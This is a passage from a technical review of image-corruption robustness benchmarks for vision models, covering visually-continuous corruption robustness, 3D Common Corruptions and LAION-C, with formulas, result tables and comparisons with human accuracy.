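The effect of a fixed setting also depends on the photograph. Brightening a dark photograph can make an object easier to see, while brightening a pale one hides it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) therefore defined strength by the visible result instead of the setting. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues) used this measure as the basis of visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR).

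The measure uses an index called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the information that a viewer could extract from the original survives in the damaged copy. For an original $x$ and a corrupted version $x'$, the visual change is

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \max\big(0,\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big)$$

A value of 0 means no loss of quality, and 1 means all the visual information is gone. VIF can exceed 1 when an alteration improves a picture, and the maximum then sets the change to 0.

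To calculate VIF, a program splits the picture into wavelet components, each of which describes detail of a certain size at a certain place. It treats damage as a weakening of each component by a factor $g$ plus added noise of variance $\sigma_d^2$, and it treats the limits of human eyesight as further noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. For a single component of variance $\sigma^2$, the ratio of surviving to original information is

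$$\mathrm{VIF} = \frac{\log\left(1 + \dfrac{g^2\sigma^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_n^2}\right)}{\log\left(1 + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)}$$

The full index adds up the information in all the components before dividing. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 15 times $\sigma_n^2$ for one component. Added noise with four times the variance of the visual noise gives a VIF of 0.5, and so does a blur that reduces the component to 45% of its original amplitude. Both corruptions therefore get a visual change of 0.5, although the noise obscures detail and the blur lowers its contrast.

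### Testing the whole visible range

VCR is a model's average accuracy when every amount of visual change from 0 to 1 counts equally:

$$\mathcal{R}_a = \int_0^1 a(v)\,dv$$

where $a(v)$ is the accuracy on images whose visual change is $v$. A second version replaces accuracy with consistency, the share of images that get the same label before and after corruption. It needs no correct labels. To estimate either one for a given corruption, Shen and colleagues proceed as follows:

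1. Draw a photograph at random, draw a setting uniformly from the corruption's full range, and apply it.
2. Calculate the visual change and put the image into one of about 40 equal intervals.
3. Repeat this for 50,000 images and calculate the model's accuracy in each interval that has enough of them.
4. Fit a smooth curve that never rises as the change grows, starting from the accuracy on clean images, and measure the area under it.

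Evenly spread settings produce unevenly spread visual changes, so some intervals contain many more images than others. This mainly affects how precise the estimate is, because every part of the curve gets the same weight in the final area.

Shen and colleagues compared their test images with ImageNet-C's for nine corruptions. They counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 images.

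| Corruption | Visible range covered by ImageNet-C (%) | By the VCR test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |

ImageNet-C has 250,000 images for each corruption, five times as many as the VCR test, so its gaps in coverage come from using only five settings. The VCR images also have gaps, because shot noise and impulse noise grow exponentially with their settings. Evenly spread settings therefore rarely produce mild noise, and the test relies on the fitted curve in that range.

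For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, and adding such images changed how some networks compared. Two versions of the NoisyMix network had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's noise, but the newer one had a higher VCR score. SIN, a network trained on stylized images, beat the related network SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but lost to it on VCR.

Shen and colleagues attribute these differences to ImageNet-C's bias towards heavy noise. Accuracy on clean images probably also contributes to the second reversal, since SIN_IN_IN had trained on ordinary photographs as well, and mildly corrupted images are nearly clean. SIN may still be the better network for very noisy pictures. The reversal shows that the range of strengths tested can determine which network ranks higher, but it doesn't show that the full range gives the right ranking for every use.

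### Comparing networks with people

To measure human accuracy, Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants online and tested 14 corruptions. Their procedure followed earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. No one saw the same photograph twice, even in a different version. Participants gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals. To compare the networks with people, the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 categories onto the same 16.

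They then drew a curve for people, $s^h(v)$, and one for each model, $s^m(v)$, and defined two scores. The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) measures how much of human performance the model matches, and the model robustness superiority index (MRSI) measures how far it exceeds people:

$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\ s^h - s^m)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s^h\,dv}, \qquad \mathrm{MRSI} = \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\ s^m - s^h)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s^m\,dv}$$

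In an invented example, people are 90% accurate up to a visual change of 0.8 and 40% accurate beyond it, while a model is 80% and 60% accurate over the same ranges. Average accuracy is 0.80 for people and 0.76 for the model. The HMRI is 0.90 and the MRSI is about 0.05. Comparing only the averages would hide the model's advantage on badly damaged images, whereas the two scores measure its strengths and weaknesses separately.

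None of the 21 networks, which date from 2023 or earlier, matched human accuracy over the whole range of Gaussian noise, although the three best exceeded it when the visual change was above 0.85. The largest remaining gaps were for blur. Three networks matched or exceeded human consistency throughout the range for Gaussian noise.

The consistency result is less impressive than it sounds. A network always gives the same answer to the same picture, so it starts with perfect consistency. No participant saw both versions of a photograph, so the human score compares answers from different people, and ordinary disagreement between them lowers it. The accuracy comparison doesn't have this problem.

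### The case for a human standard

Hu and colleagues state the principle as a requirement that if a change to a picture doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the system's either. This is most persuasive for systems that take over a human task, such as driving. If people can still recognise a car through frost, the picture contains enough information, and a network that misses the car has failed to use that information.

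Human performance also helps keep a benchmark's labels valid, because it shows when a corruption has hidden the object. Mu and Gilmer relied on their own inspection to check this, but an experiment with many participants gives better evidence. Li and colleagues also ran such an experiment for LAION-C.

To find the limits, Hu and colleagues briefly showed images to about 2,000 people and asked whether each contained a car. They tested eight corruptions, with 1,000 images for each and five answers per image. The limit for each corruption is roughly the visual change at which human accuracy is significantly lower than on the original images. A system passes if it is at least as accurate on corrupted images within that limit as on the originals.

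A system passes only if the test results rule out too large a drop in accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50's estimated accuracy dropped by 0.45 percentage points, but the network failed because a drop of up to about 1.5 points remained possible at the chosen confidence level. This strictness suits a safety requirement, but a researcher who wants to rank models would learn more from the size of the drop.

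A benchmark can include corruptions too strong for people to recognise the image. The networks that beat people in heavy noise evidently used information that people missed when they saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. People might recognise more with more time, so the human limit measured this way may be too low. The human standard is also too low for some uses. Drivers crash in fog, for example, so a self-driving car may need to detect objects in fog better than they do.

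### Equal visibility is not equal difficulty or frequency

The limits that Hu and colleagues measured differ greatly between corruptions. On ImageNet photographs, people tolerated a visual change of 0.98 from defocus blur, 0.91 from Gaussian noise and 0.77 from contrast change, but only 0.48 from colour jitter. The limit for JPEG compression was 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. People can therefore tolerate a visual change of 0.7 for one corruption or dataset but not for another.

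Quality indices only approximate human judgement. *A comprehensive evaluation of full-reference image quality assessment algorithms on KADID-10k* (Varga, 2019) compared 29 indices with crowdsourced ratings. The best index had a rank correlation of 0.885 with the ratings, and a version of VIF had the fourth lowest, 0.65. Noisy ratings can't explain the 0.65, because Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between separate groups of their raters.

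VIF did much better within some types of distortion. Its correlation was 0.94 for Gaussian blur and 0.87 for white noise, but 0.46 for contrast and 0.39 for a uniform shift in brightness. VCR mostly needs an index that works within one corruption at a time, so its curves for blur and noise are more reliable than those for colour and brightness. An error in the index matters less when a model is compared with people, because it affects both curves, but it can distort a VCR score reported on its own.

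*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth, sets corruption strengths by structural similarity, an index that equals 1 for identical pictures. To make the corruptions look about equally strong, it adjusted the target value by hand, using 0.7 for blur, colour, weather and quality effects but 0.2 for noise. For five of the corruptions, it then showed people three strengths and asked which was clearly visible but still plausible. On average, 87% of the answers agreed with the chosen values. This supports the adjustment and shows that a single value wouldn't have worked for all types.

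A network's performance can differ even more sharply between two corruptions that measure almost the same. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of systems that look for missing people in aerial photographs, includes haze from smoke and haze from dust. At the strongest level, the two leave almost identical contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489). On one dataset, a detector found 39% of the people through the smoke but only 6% through the dust. Contrast is a cruder measure than VIF, but the same problem can arise with any index that reduces damage to one number.

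Visibility also doesn't indicate how often a corruption occurs. VCR gives a barely noticeable blur the same weight as one that destroys the picture, though a camera with good autofocus might produce the first every day and the second almost never. If $p(v)$ is the share of a camera's pictures with visual change $v$, and $a(v)$ is the model's accuracy on them, the expected accuracy is $\int p(v)\,a(v)\,dv$. This equals the VCR score only if $p$ is flat or the accuracy doesn't depend on $v$. Shen and colleagues allow for other weights and suggest giving heavy snow more weight for a system used in the Arctic. Since VCR estimates the whole accuracy curve, a user who knows the frequencies can apply them without testing the model again. This is an advantage over five fixed levels, but the user still needs another source for the frequencies.

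### The choice of types remains open

A measure of strength can be applied to any list of suitable corruptions, so it can't be used to decide which ones belong on the list. For VCR, Shen and colleagues took nine corruptions from ImageNet-C, four from a software library and one from Geirhos and colleagues. VIF narrows the choice only by excluding corruptions it can't measure, such as rotation and other geometric changes.

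Hu and colleagues chose their corruption types by a separate procedure. They began with 50 available transformations and a checklist of hazards for computer vision, from which they kept 954 relevant entries. Of the 50 transformations, 45 could produce one of these hazards, and 31 of those could be varied continuously. Allowing only one transformation per hazard left eight. This procedure ties each corruption to something that can go wrong in use, but it doesn't rank the hazards by likelihood.

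The human data could still help remove duplicates. Shen and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell similarly across four kinds of noise, and also across five kinds of blur, including glass blur but not motion blur. They propose measuring people on one corruption from each group and reusing the result for the others. But the noises were not interchangeable for networks, most of which came closer to human performance on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise. Mintun and colleagues had also found that glass blur was close to a noise augmentation by their feature-based distance. A builder who kept only one corruption from each human group could therefore miss differences that affect model performance.

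Judging corruptions by appearance can also hide their causes. Becker and colleagues point out that defocus, camera movement and a phone's smoothing software can all produce similar-looking blur. But defocus blur depends on how far away each object is, movement blur depends on the exposure time, and software often smooths the whole picture evenly. A detector that works under uniform Gaussian blur may still fail when only the background is out of focus. Becker and colleagues therefore label each corruption by both its visible effect and where it arises: the scene, the lens or sensor, image processing, or transmission.

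## 3D Common Corruptions: effects chosen for physical realism

Most benchmark corruptions treat a photograph as flat, so a uniform blur softens a toucan and the hills behind it equally. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, argued that such images are unlikely to occur in the real world. They built 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC), a benchmark in which most effects depend on the layout of the scene.

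In real scenes, fog hides distant objects more than near ones, sideways camera motion blurs near objects more than distant ones, and lamps cast shadows. Real obstructions are objects in front of other objects, whereas the usual synthetic obstruction is a blank patch in a random place.

### Twenty corruptions and what they require

Most of these effects require a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. Others require a mesh, a 3D model of the surfaces in the scene.

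| Type | Corruptions | Made from | In the ImageNet version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of field | Near focus, far focus | Depth map | Both |
| Camera motion | Blur from moving across the view, blur from moving along it | Depth map | Both |
| Weather | 3D fog | Depth map | Yes |
| Video | Two kinds of compression, bit errors | Depth map | All three |
| Lighting | Flash, shadow, several lights | Mesh | Flash only |
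| View changes | Field of view, camera roll, camera pitch, jitter | Mesh | None |
| Semantics | Occlusion, scale | Mesh with labelled objects | None |
| Noise | Low-light noise, ISO noise, fewer colour levels | The image alone | All three |

The fog comes from a standard optical model:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the clean image's brightness at pixel $x$, $I(x)$ is the foggy image's brightness, and $A$ is the brightness of the light scattered by the fog. The share of the scene's light that reaches the camera, $t(x)$, falls as the distance $d(x)$ or the fog's thickness $\beta$ increases.

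Suppose a dark surface has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fog has a brightness of $A = 0.8$ and a $\beta$ of 0.05 per metre. At 5 metres, 78% of the surface's light gets through and the pixel has a brightness of 0.33. At 50 metres, only 8% gets through and the pixel has a brightness of 0.75, which is close to that of the fog.

In this formula, the contrast between two surfaces at the same distance shrinks by the factor $t$, so if everything in a picture is about equally far away, 3D fog just reduces contrast uniformly and shifts the picture towards the fog's colour. Depth should therefore matter less for a close-up of a toucan than for a street with cars at many distances. The model also assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere, whereas ImageNet-C's fog follows a random cloud pattern but ignores distance.

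For depth of field, the program divides the scene into layers by distance and picks a region to keep sharp. It blurs each layer according to its distance from that region and puts the layers back together. For motion blur, it turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera through it, fills the gaps that open behind near objects, and blends the resulting views.

Kar and colleagues applied 14 of the corruptions at five strengths to 16,000 photographs of building interiors from the Taskonomy dataset, which gave about 1.1 million images. They set the strengths by structural similarity, so that a corruption with a counterpart in ImageNet-C has the same average similarity to the clean images at each level in both benchmarks. For the six view changes and semantic effects, they rendered 32,000 images of scanned rooms with smoothly changing settings.

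ImageNet has no depth maps, so ImageNet-3DCC, the ImageNet version of the benchmark, uses depth estimated by a neural network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues added it to *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust models, in May 2022, partly because its corruptions are more realistic. Researchers still use it. Yang and colleagues report results on it, as does *Later Is Better* (2026), a study of ways to make image models more efficient.

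A smaller share of the corruptions in later versions use the scene's geometry. In the original, 17 of the 20 do, compared with nine of the 12 in ImageNet-3DCC and five of the eight that *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) used to test object detectors. Both shorter lists omit occlusion by a real object, one of the clearest improvements over flat effects.

### Did defences against flat corruptions carry over?

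Kar and colleagues worked mainly with networks that estimate depth or surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face. The table gives surface-normal errors, multiplied by 100, for one network design trained in different ways. The last column is for images whose focus effects came from Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for photorealistic effects.

| Training | 2D corruptions | 3DCC | After Effects |
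|---|---|---|---|
| Taskonomy | 7.47 | 6.89 | 12.39 |
| A larger, more varied collection | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 |
| The same, with 2D corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 |
| The same, with 2D and 3D corruptions | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 |

Training on 2D corruptions lowered the error on those corruptions by 10% but the error on 3DCC by only 3%. Using more varied photographs lowered the 3DCC error by 11%. Other defences, including DeepAugment and adversarial training, also did better than an ordinary network, but their accuracy stayed far below that network's accuracy on clean images.

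Networks that had not trained on corruptions made smaller errors on the 3D set than on the 2D set, so the 3D set was not harder in itself. The last row of the table needs some caution, because the 3D training used depth of field, camera motion and lighting, all of which are in the 3DCC test. The same training also lowered the error on 2D corruptions by 8%, which is more impressive.

Training on flat corruptions lowered the error on the After Effects images by 17%, far more than on 3DCC, even though the blur in these images depends on distance. This is probably because the 2D set contains several blurs, and learning to handle uniform blur helps with blur that varies. Adding the 3D corruptions to the training lowered the error by a further 24%, so geometry mattered, but flat blur was a useful approximation.

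For ImageNet classifiers, Kar and colleagues report broadly similar trends on the 2D and 3D sets, with some differences. ANT beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, but they perform about equally on ImageNet-3DCC. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix helped much more on the 2D set than on the 3D set. These differences can't be attributed to geometry alone, because the benchmarks also contain different kinds of corruption. For instance, ImageNet-3DCC includes video compression but not snow.

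A larger comparison suggests that the 3D set adds little when researchers rank ordinary networks. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested 32 networks on both benchmarks in *Larger is not Better*. The correlation between mCE on ImageNet-C and mCE on ImageNet-3DCC, calculated from their published scores, is 0.98. CoAtNet-0 is an exception, beating ResNet-50 by two points on ImageNet-C but losing to it by 1.6 on ImageNet-3DCC.

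Much of that agreement arises because classifiers that are more accurate on clean images tend to do better on both benchmarks. The correlation is only about 0.6 for relative mCE, which measures how much corruption increases a classifier's error. A researcher who wants the most accurate network for corrupted photographs could therefore use either benchmark, but one studying the losses caused by corruption would learn something from running both.

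Kar and colleagues also measured redundancy by recording how much each corruption changed one ordinary network's predictions, then correlating these changes between corruptions. The mean correlation was 0.32 among the 2D corruptions, 0.28 among the 3D ones and 0.30 between the two sets. They conclude that 3DCC is diverse and doesn't overlap much with the 2D set.

The figures only weakly support that conclusion. A typical 3D corruption correlates almost as strongly with a typical 2D one (0.30) as the 2D corruptions do with one another (0.32). The correlations also come from a single network, so they don't measure overlap as Laugros and colleagues define it. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance the types of corruption.

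### Checking the realism

Labelled photographs with real corruptions are scarce, so Kar and colleagues compared their focus effects with versions made in After Effects. They made 200 images both ways and ran a network on them. The network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. Ordinary defocus blur and shot noise matched the After Effects images much less well.

That is good evidence for near and far focus, but these are only two of the 20 corruptions, and the standard of comparison is itself synthetic.

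Estimated depth adds its own errors. To measure their effect, Kar and colleagues made 1,280 corrupted images from scanned rooms, once with the true depth and once with estimated depth. A network's errors on the two versions correlated at 0.90 for near focus, 0.78 for fog and 0.69 for far focus. At 0.69, the errors with estimated depth account for less than half of the variation in the errors with true depth. A correlation also would not reveal a constant bias, such as depth errors that make every picture somewhat harder.

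In the fog formula, distance and thickness appear only as the product $\beta d$, so a distance estimate that makes everything 20% too far away has the same effect as slightly thicker fog. If the estimate is 20% too high for only one object, that object loses 5% of its remaining contrast at 5 metres and 39% at 50 metres, using the fog in the example above. Mistakes about distant objects are therefore the most damaging, and distant objects are also where 3D fog differs most from a flat effect.

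Later benchmark builders have accepted this drawback. *RobustSpring* applies corruptions that stay consistent over time, in depth and between the two cameras of a stereo pair. It uses estimated depth because the true depth values are part of the test set's hidden answers.

### Where in the camera's work a corruption arises

Physically realistic corruptions can also be chosen by starting from their causes. In their 2021 review, Drenkow and colleagues use a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, to show how an image is produced. The objects of interest and their environment make up a scene, a sensor captures it, and a rendering step such as compression produces the final image. Corruptions can enter at the environment, the sensor or the rendering step.

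| Source | Examples | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Weather, lighting, glare, objects in the way | 9 |
| Sensor | Noise, blur, lens distortion, contrast | 25 |
| Rendering | Compression, filters, fewer colour levels | 7 |
| A combination | | 13 |

Nearly half of the 53 studies tested only sensor effects. (The counts add up to 54, so one study was presumably counted twice.) Sorting ImageNet-3DCC in the same way gives six sensor effects, four rendering effects and only two environmental effects, fog and flash. The benchmark makes individual effects more realistic, but it doesn't correct the neglect of environmental effects.

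Drenkow and colleagues use the diagram to define what a robustness test should contain. Each stage has a probability distribution over its possible conditions, and a corruption is a condition $e$ in the tail of that distribution:

$$p(E = e) < \delta$$

for some small $\delta$. A test then raises the probability of the rare condition and leaves the rest of the process alone. For a system that reads street signs, this means testing every kind of sign in snow, with the same signs and the same camera. Moving the system to another country would be a distribution shift instead, because the signs themselves would change.

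On this view, a benchmark's corruptions must correspond to rare but real conditions. Drenkow and colleagues found that researchers made this connection "loosely, if at all". They suggest estimating how probable these conditions are from records such as the time, place and camera settings.

This can be consistent with ImageNet-C's choice of common corruptions if "common" means familiar and "rare" means a small share of all pictures. But the two criteria conflict for some users. Blur was too common in the blind photographers' pictures to be in the tail, yet a test designed for that application would still have to include it.

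### Realistic pictures of unlikely conditions

3DCC meets only part of the review's demand. The optical model predicts how fog would look at a given thickness, but not how often fog that thick occurs. Kar and colleagues' first dataset puts fog inside buildings, where it almost never occurs, although the simulated fog follows the laws of optics. Smoke might look similar, but the benchmark would then need an estimate of how often smoke occurs where the user's camera operates.

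Real image corruptions also occur together. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera in dim light, where each way to brighten the photograph has a side effect. Opening the aperture narrows the range of distances in focus, lengthening the exposure adds motion blur, and raising the sensor's sensitivity adds noise. A dark photograph may show all three effects, and reducing one tends to increase another. 3DCC has a realistic version of each effect but applies them one at a time.

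To see whether combinations matter, Drenkow and colleagues invented ten sets of conditions. Each has five corruptions from ImageNet-C, with random causal links that make the strength of one depend on others. They then measured how accuracy changed when they forced one corruption $V$ from absent to mild and let the rest follow:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V = 0)]$$

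$M$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $do$ means that the researcher sets the value instead of observing it.

Mild impulse noise on its own lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 29.1 points and that of a newer network, ConvNeXt-B, by 12.4 points. In one of the combinations, it accounted for drops of 12.4 and 12.5 points. The difference between the networks almost disappeared, perhaps because the other corruptions had already caused many of the errors that noise would have caused. A test of isolated corruptions, however realistic, can therefore give a wrong estimate of how much a network would gain from a less noisy camera.

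Because the links in this experiment were random, the results show that combinations can matter but not how they matter for any actual camera. Drenkow and colleagues had to simulate the links because public image collections rarely keep the exposure, aperture and sensitivity settings. Their method can estimate the same effects from ordinary photographs if these settings were recorded and someone can draw a plausible causal diagram. In the simulations, the estimates were within one percentage point of the true values on average, and adding or removing a few arrows in the diagram changed them little.

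Choosing corruptions for realism also favours effects that a program can derive from the available data. A program can add fog using only distance and a chosen thickness, and fog is the only weather in 3DCC. Rain, snow and a dirty lens are missing, although *CrowdCC* has shown that builders can at least match synthetic rain and snow to the appearance of real photographs. A car's vision system could therefore pass every test in 3DCC without being tested on views through a wet windscreen. Kar and colleagues call their list a starter set, to which others can add effects for particular uses.

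## LAION-C: corruptions chosen because models have not seen them

A model's training data may already contain thousands of examples of a corruption, however realistic it is. Li and colleagues think this is true of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and in 2025 they published LAION-C as an alternative. They chose six distortions that they expect to be very rare even in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images used to train many vision models. One version, LAION-400M, has about 400 million images.

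### The exposure argument

ImageNet consists mostly of clean photographs, with little fog or heavy noise, so a network trained on it has to generalise to recognise a toucan through noise. The web is full of blurred snapshots, grainy night photographs and repeatedly compressed pictures. When a model trained on such images scores well on ImageNet-C, it may be generalising, or it may have seen similar corruptions in training. Li and colleagues think that web-trained models have probably seen every realistic corruption. If so, a test of generalisation needs corruptions that are rare even on the web, although this makes them highly artificial.

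The best evidence that exposure matters comes from experiments on CLIP, a model that learns to match web images with their captions. *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* (2023) retrained CLIP on versions of LAION without the images most similar to several older test sets. Accuracy fell on some of the test sets but stayed high overall. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed whole styles instead, for example by training a model only on natural photographs and testing it on drawings and paintings. It found that much of CLIP's success with a style depended on having that style in the training data. Both experiments concern the content and style of images rather than corruptions, so they make exposure a plausible explanation for high ImageNet-C scores but don't measure its effect on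 them.

Recent results on single corruptions only partly fit the explanation. In *VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026), JPEG compression, which is everywhere on the web, did far less harm than the much rarer elastic transformation, as the explanation predicts. But when *SwordBench* (May 2026) applied all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, only Gaussian and shot noise at severity 4 lowered accuracy consistently across the networks it tested. Grainy photographs are common online, so exposure alone does not explain why noise was the exception, unless noise that heavy is rare there.

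The second result also suggests that parts of ImageNet-C now do little to distinguish between models. Li and colleagues call its scores saturated, but the average accuracy of their models was only around 60% or somewhat above, so "saturated" describes the strongest models better than the whole group.

### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues started from a larger pool of distortions, each aimed at an aspect of vision such as texture, colour or edges. Current models coped well with the simpler ones, so the team kept six that were harder, seemed too exotic to occur often on the web, and tested an ability relevant to recognising objects.

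| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest and strongest settings | Ability it is meant to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the picture with a patch of another photograph in a similar colour | Tiles 4 and 28 pixels wide | Seeing the whole picture despite misleading small ones |
| Glitch | Moves random regions sideways, displaces the colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 4 and 20 regions | Recognition without texture |
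| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent lines in the local average colour | 224 and 60 vertical sections | Recognition without texture |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 and 1,000 shapes | Completing a partly hidden object; ignoring odd colours |
| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other photographs at random places | 100 and 1,200 patches | Seeing the whole picture despite misleading small ones |
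| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | Brightness changes of 50 and of 150 to 255 | Adapting to local lighting |

(The paper's text describes the mosaic setting as the number of tiles along each side, but its table calls it a tile size. Only the second reading makes sense, because accuracy falls as the number rises.)

Li and colleagues tuned the strongest of the five levels until accuracy fell to chance for either people or a medium-sized vision transformer, a common type of network that processes a picture as a grid of patches. They spaced the other levels so that accuracy declined gradually from nearly perfect.

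To allow comparison with people, LAION-C merges 285 ImageNet categories into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and tool, so random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. It uses 273 photographs for each broad category, excluding any that show objects from two categories. Six distortions at five levels each bring the total to 131,040 images, which the paper describes as enough to detect a difference of three percentage points between models.

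### Is LAION-C really new to the models?

Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. This shows that LAION contains such images, but not how many. They report no matching search for their own six distortions, which would have been more informative. LAION presumably contains some photomosaics, which are a familiar kind of poster, and some glitchy pictures, since Li and colleagues based their glitch effect on a public program for making them.

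The paper's second argument is that difficulty can indicate whether a test is new to a model. If a model solves a test almost perfectly, either it generalises very well or the test is not new to it. If the same model does much worse on another test, that test is probably newer to it. On versions of the two benchmarks with the same 16 categories, accuracy had levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C.

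The difficulty of these distortions is weak evidence that they are new to models, because Li and colleagues selected them for being hard and then tuned them until accuracy reached chance. Adding more Gaussian noise could make images just as hard to classify, but the noise would be no newer to models. Some of the difficulty also comes from missing information. The geometric shapes hide 62% of the object at the mildest level and 93% at the strongest, and even the best human participant identified only 40% of those images.

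A large accuracy gap between ImageNet-C and LAION-C can arise without any difference in exposure. *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, April 2026) tested a vision transformer trained on ImageNet rather than the web, so web images had not made ImageNet-C's corruptions familiar to it. The model was 49.8% accurate on ImageNet-C at the strongest level, but only 16.2% accurate with LAION-C's distortions at the middle level.

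Novel distortions can also be easy. One vision transformer that OpenAI had pretrained on web images scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard, probably because a network that processes small patches can adjust to the brightness of each one. It seems less likely that the model had already seen this distortion, as judging novelty by difficulty might suggest, because the web probably holds few photographs with a checkerboard of brightness laid over them.

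The third piece of evidence is a distance between sets of images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network turns each image into a vector of features. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average vectors of two sets, and the matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the vectors vary within each set, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

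Using features from a CLIP model, Li and colleagues found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

These distances are better evidence than difficulty because they don't involve accuracy scores, but they have three problems. The first is that part of both distances may have nothing to do with corruption. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* recreated ImageNet by searching LAION's captions, and the resulting collection looked distinctly different from the original, with much more variety within each category. Both benchmarks corrupt ImageNet photographs, so they would be some distance from LAION even without the corruptions. Li and colleagues do not give the distance for uncorrupted ImageNet photographs, which would show how much each set of corruptions adds.

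The choice of CLIP also affects the distances, because a network that has learned to ignore blur will give a blurred toucan nearly the same features as a sharp one. The shorter distance for ImageNet-C may therefore reflect how well CLIP handles blur rather than how often blur occurs in LAION. It doesn't show whether CLIP handles blur because of exposure or because it generalises, which is the question the new benchmark is supposed to help answer.

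The FID also compares whole collections, but a few images may be enough to expose a model to a corruption. If one image in 10,000 were a photomosaic, LAION-400M would contain 40,000 of them, and its average features would hardly change. Mintun and colleagues had already rejected the distance between averages as a measure of exposure for this reason. The distance from each LAION-C image to its nearest neighbours in LAION would be a more direct check.

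The six distortions are still unlikely to be common. They look strange, and the FID supports that impression. LAION-C's distortions are probably newer to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's, but it is hard to say by how much, or whether all six are equally new.

### What the scores show about models and people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024 that also answer questions in text. They also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student judged 600 pictures with two of the six distortions, which gave 11,400 answers in total. The warm-up used other distortions so nobody could practise on the ones in the test.

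The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels, as published in 2025. EVA and EVA-02 are large vision transformers.

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitch | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| EVA | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
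| EVA-02 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unfamiliar images, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. They take this as a sign that models have become better at handling the unexpected, and have not just been trained on more kinds of corruption.

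This comparison depends heavily on which distortions are included. On the mosaic, vertical lines and glitch distortions, the best people average 64.0%, EVA-02 63.3% and EVA 57.7%. On the other three, the figures are 46.5%, 70.2% and 77.2%. A benchmark with only the first three would put people slightly ahead of both models, and EVA-02 ahead of EVA. The "best person" also differs between distortions, since nobody judged more than two.

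Models also reach their scores differently. Li and colleagues measured how often a person and a model are right and wrong on the same images, using

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

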